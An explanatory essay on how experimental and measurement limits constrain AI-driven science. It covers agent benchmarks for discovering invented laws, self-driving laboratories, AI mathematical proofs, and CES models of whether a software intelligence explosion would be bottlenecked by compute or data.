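Many experiments take only minutes, and AI agents can already choose and run some of them. People who doubt that measurement limits AI therefore argue that an AI short of data could collect more. How much this helps depends on how well the agent chooses its experiments and how long each one takes. A trial of a slow-acting drug, for example, takes years however well researchers plan it.

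### Discovering invented laws

An agent that rediscovers a known law may only be remembering it, so researchers test agents in simulated worlds with invented laws. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five such worlds for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, and describe them in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five rules unlike anything on Earth and three to six imaginary instruments.

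The Albert system gives a language model several roles in turn. After initial exploration, the model proposes rival hypotheses and experiments to test them, then picks one experiment and runs it. It repeats this until it submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, which included some rules that no model found. So GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules. Rowstron and Chadha report that scores improved a lot over the previous six months.

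The scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only its best run, so a model that fully solves a world in a third of its runs would get full marks for it about 70% of the time. They also took no points off for false rules. A report with three true rules and two invented ones would score the same as a report with only the three true ones, though the second would be much more useful to a scientist.

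Albert could experiment freely within its 24 hours, and its instruments could observe everything in the worlds. It therefore probably missed the rules it didn't find because of failures of reasoning, including reasoning about what to try next, rather than a shortage of available data.

Rowstron and Chadha also asked each model to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, but each later one reduced the final score. The readings were noisy and the score depended on the alloy's true quality, so a model that trusted its best reading was at a disadvantage. If someone measures 100 equally good alloys once each, the highest reading will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise too high.

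When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best alloys on average, but it used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's programs often searched huge numbers of candidates and ran out of time, while GPT-5.4 tried small changes to its best alloy so far. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, it used only about 22 experiments. More reasoning replaced some measurements here, but letting the models write programs and keep notes didn't reliably raise their scores.

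### More measurements or better reasoning

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how much extra measurements and better methods contribute. An agent has to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and the variables' names are meaningless. It has a fixed budget for data. Observations use little of the budget, while experiments, in which the agent sets some of the variables itself, use more.

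Indirect effects make the task harder. Suppose a heater warms a tank, and the tank's temperature affects how much of a chemical forms in it. Turning up the heater increases the yield, so the heater looks like a direct cause. But if an experimenter ran a controlled experiment, turning up the heater while keeping the tank's temperature fixed, the yield would not change.

Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, and it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds. It succeeded in only nine when the experiments had let the other variables change. When the agent had to choose its own experiments, it almost never ran a controlled one. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it could test more variables with the same uncontrolled method.

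With some basic statistical tools and the smallest budget, the agent did better than it had with 125 times that budget and no tools. Liu and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure that looks for likely causes and then runs one controlled test on each variable. On the standard budget it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, so the agent could have collected enough data and failed because it collected the wrong data. With a fifth of that budget the procedure succeeded in only 60 trials, so at that level the amount of data probably did matter.

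The tools worked mainly by extracting more information from observations that were easy to collect. This was possible because the agent could observe every variable that mattered. In the survey of walking and back pain, people might have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and better statistics could not have corrected for those differences.

Models can learn part of the missing skill from instructions. Liu and colleagues wrote a five-step procedure for three models that had never run a controlled experiment. With it, the models averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per attempt and succeeded 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments without being told to, succeeded every time, but it was tested on only 15 worlds.

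Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, compared what models could predict with no data, with four observations that the researchers had chosen, and with experiments that the models chose themselves. The laws came from classic science or from papers published between April and September 2026. Zhao and colleagues also made altered versions of each law that a model could not have read about. A prediction score of 1 means no error, and 0.5 means that the average error just equals the permitted tolerance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored as follows when it had to find the law without a list of candidates:

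| Law | No data | Four preset observations | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic law | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Law from a 2026 paper | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Altered version of the 2026 law | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Without data, a model did worse the less it could know beforehand. Giving it four observations improved every score, and letting it choose its own experiments further improved its scores on unfamiliar laws. It could run any number of experiments, so some of this further gain came from having more data.

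With equal numbers of observations, the models did worse when they chose the experiments. On altered laws from the 2026 papers, GPT-6 Astra made accurate enough predictions in 65% of attempts when it received eight preset observations, but in only 31% when it had to choose the eight itself. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because an attempt that would have succeeded after a ninth experiment counted as a failure. Still, the preset observations seem to have covered the possibilities better than the model's own choices.

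A model could also make accurate predictions without finding the law. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure was to fit the data with the wrong formula, often a polynomial. Many formulas pass close to the same few points. When Zhao and colleagues instead told GPT-6 Astra that the law was one of two given formulas, a single experiment was enough to identify the right formula in over 95% of attempts. Choosing between two formulas takes only one bit of information, and the researchers' simulators added no noise.

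Other tests give the agent less help. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which an agent must work out a hidden force law from the noisy paths of particles. The agent gets 16 rounds of experiments, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026). *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes worlds with altered physical laws, where the agent can move objects and build tools but isn't told that there is anything to find. Only one of twelve models discovered any of the altered laws.

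Improving an agent's underlying model may matter more than giving the agent more tools and roles. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of why some agents succeed at scientific tasks and others fail. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the analysis could explain, while the surrounding software accounted for 1.5%.

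### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

In a real laboratory, the agent also has to wait for the equipment and deal with its faults. Self-driving laboratories combine robots with a program that chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives three examples: Clio, which mixes battery electrolytes and measures their properties; CAMEO, which selects alloys to measure with X-rays; and SAMPLE, which designs, makes and tests enzymes. Two others are A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, and a system at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells.

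| Laboratory | Experiments | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO (2020) | 19 rounds | A new material for computer memory, with about a tenth of the usual measurements |
| Clio (2022) | 42 in two working days | Six electrolytes for fast charging |
| A-Lab (2023) | 355 recipes in 17 days | 41 of 58 target compounds |
| SAMPLE (2024) | Less than 2% of 1,352 possible enzymes | Enzymes that withstand at least 12 °C more heat |
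| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | More than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds | 40% lower cost for one protein |

CAMEO, Clio and SAMPLE show that choosing experiments well can greatly reduce how many a laboratory needs. They choose experiments using specialised statistical methods, not language models. The size of the reduction depends on what they are compared with. Clio was about six times faster than a random search on the same robot, but a competent chemist would also beat a random search. In the Ginkgo experiment, robots ran thousands of reactions at once, which saved time without reducing the number of measurements. The companies reported the figures themselves, and the mixture might work less well for other proteins.

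A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray patterns of the products, and a program compared these with the patterns expected from the target compounds. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas A-Lab had predicted compounds in which each element has its own positions. The robots had made and measured the samples, but the program had misread the results. The A-Lab team replied that it had wanted to demonstrate an autonomous laboratory, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

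Bisht and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, which is dismissing a correct result because it is surprising. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw an electron diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. He had discovered quasicrystals, whose atoms are arranged in an ordered pattern that never repeats exactly, and he later won a Nobel prize for it. Bisht and colleagues think a program trained on the published literature would probably have dismissed the pattern as an error. Even when its measurements are correct, an agent that runs its own experiments needs good judgement about surprising results.

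Laboratories also leave data unpublished that could help. Ding describes a program that learned from old records of chemical reactions, including failed ones that nobody had published. The conditions it recommended for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists. Training a model only on published papers would have left out these failures, even though chemists had already spent time and materials on them.

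### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Whether a mathematical statement follows from the axioms doesn't depend on any observation of the world. The difficulty is finding the proof, which is a computational limit. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Bisht and colleagues point out that the proof assistant accepts the proof or reports the errors within seconds, while calculating whether a material is stable takes hours and trying to make the material can take months.

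DeBardeleben gives an example of how quickly results can accumulate when they are easy to check. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks in which each point has at most a certain number of links and any two points are at most a certain number of steps apart. A computer can check a claimed record by counting the steps. The table has 126 entries, and by 7 October its log for 2026 listed 192 new records, affecting 80 of them. DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

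Most of the year's best-known AI results were proofs. In May OpenAI announced a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Noga Alon, published remarks on it. In September, after using as many as 10,000 agents, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down after a finite time. A month later, DeBardeleben still called the result a claim.

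The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October fall into 372 groups of related results, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI says the others may contain errors. Even a Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches its title. People can do all of this checking by reading, so more AI reasoning could speed it up too.

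### Speeding up thought alone

Thinking faster helps less when ideas take longer to check. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes an hour of thought, and an AI does that thinking 1,000 times faster, in 3.6 seconds. If a proof assistant checks the result in ten seconds, the whole attempt becomes about 265 times faster, but if the check takes a month in a laboratory, the attempt becomes only about 0.1% faster.

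Most projects fall somewhere in between. If thinking takes 80% of a project's time, Duraisamy's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.8), or fivefold. A ten-month project would still need two months of experiments even if thinking were instant. If thinking were ten times faster, the project would take 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

This assumes that better reasoning doesn't change the experiments. If an AI could get the same answer from half as many experiments, and they ran one after another, they would take one month instead of two and the maximum speed-up would be tenfold.

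Economists have a more flexible formula, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It lets thought and experiments replace each other to some degree. If both count equally and each has the value 1 today, the pace of progress is

(½ × thought^*ρ* + ½ × experiments^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *ρ* describes how easily one replaces the other. A value near zero means that extra thought can make up for many missing experiments. A strongly negative value means that it can't. If *ρ* is negative and thought grows without limit, thought^*ρ* shrinks to zero. With experiments fixed at 1, the pace can then never exceed

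(½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*).

For *ρ* = −0.2 this is 2^5, or 32.

| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times more thought | With a million times more | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Duraisamy's formula is the special case in which *ρ* is −1. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to thought. If thought counts for 80% instead of half, the ceiling is 5 when *ρ* is −1 but 3,125 when *ρ* is −0.2. Small disagreements about *ρ* or this weight can therefore produce very large disagreements about what a superintelligence could do.

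### Experiments in AI research

These formulas matter most in the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI software, which would design better software still, without needing more computer chips. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new design works until they train a model with it, and training uses computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, experiments could delay each round of improvement.

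The outcome of training a model follows from its program and its data, so an AI experiment is itself a calculation. The limit on these experiments is therefore computational, unlike the shortage of laboratory results in chemistry. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with an example that is impossible in practice, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers work out the result of a training run in their heads.

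Economists' estimates of *ρ* for labour and machines elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling on AI progress between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. The research group Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that *ρ* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Most of the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to machines changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

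A commenter on the post raised another objection to low ceilings. The computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour of AI researchers grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If neither could replace the other, researchers should have far more computing power than they could use, but they still want more. The post's author agreed that this counts against the simple formula, but noted that the largest training runs grew too, so the number of experiments at, say, 1% of that size may hardly have changed. If progress depends on those large experiments, the formula with a low ceiling could still be right.

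Present evidence can't settle the value of *ρ*. DeBardeleben reports OpenAI's figure that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, thought would have increased 4.1-fold. With a fixed number of experiments and equal shares, the formula would then predict a pace between 1.6 times (*ρ* = −1) and 2.0 times (*ρ* = 0) the old one. OpenAI also increased its computing power, and it can't measure its scientific progress precisely enough to detect such a small difference. The predictions differ greatly only after thought has grown by a factor of thousands.

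A different possible obstacle is a shortage of training data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this shortage will slow such an explosion but not stop it. Present systems learn mostly from text and examples that people made. Once AI systems invent their own methods, no textbooks or large collections of examples will exist for those methods, so the systems will have to create both. They will also have to produce examples better than any person's, which is harder than collecting good human ones.

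Forethought argues that these handicaps apply equally to every step. Suppose successive improvements would take 12 months, then 8, then 5.3, each taking a third less time than the one before. If the handicaps make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If the multiplier grew by half at every step, from 1.5 to 2.25 and so on, each improvement would take 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

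Forethought considers a shortage of computing power more serious. Some improvements in AI software only work with larger training runs. If half of past progress depended on growth in training runs, progress with a fixed supply of chips would be half as responsive to research effort. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If efficiency would otherwise double 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, it would now double only 0.75 times, and progress would slow down. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

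Forethought also expects AI systems to learn most ordinary jobs quickly after an intelligence explosion, because by then they would learn from examples as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of experience. Forethought acknowledges that firms might refuse to share them. Recordings of chemists could teach an AI chemists' skills, but not whether an untested material will survive an extreme environment.

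Another commenter on the post about computing power objected that nobody gets better at chemistry by experimenting with computer chips. The author answered that AI systems could learn faster from the same laboratory work, because every copy could learn from every result. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human chemist might see ten of them, while each copy of the AI would see all 1,000. This would help the AI choose later experiments better, so it might need fewer of them, but a laboratory would still have to run them.
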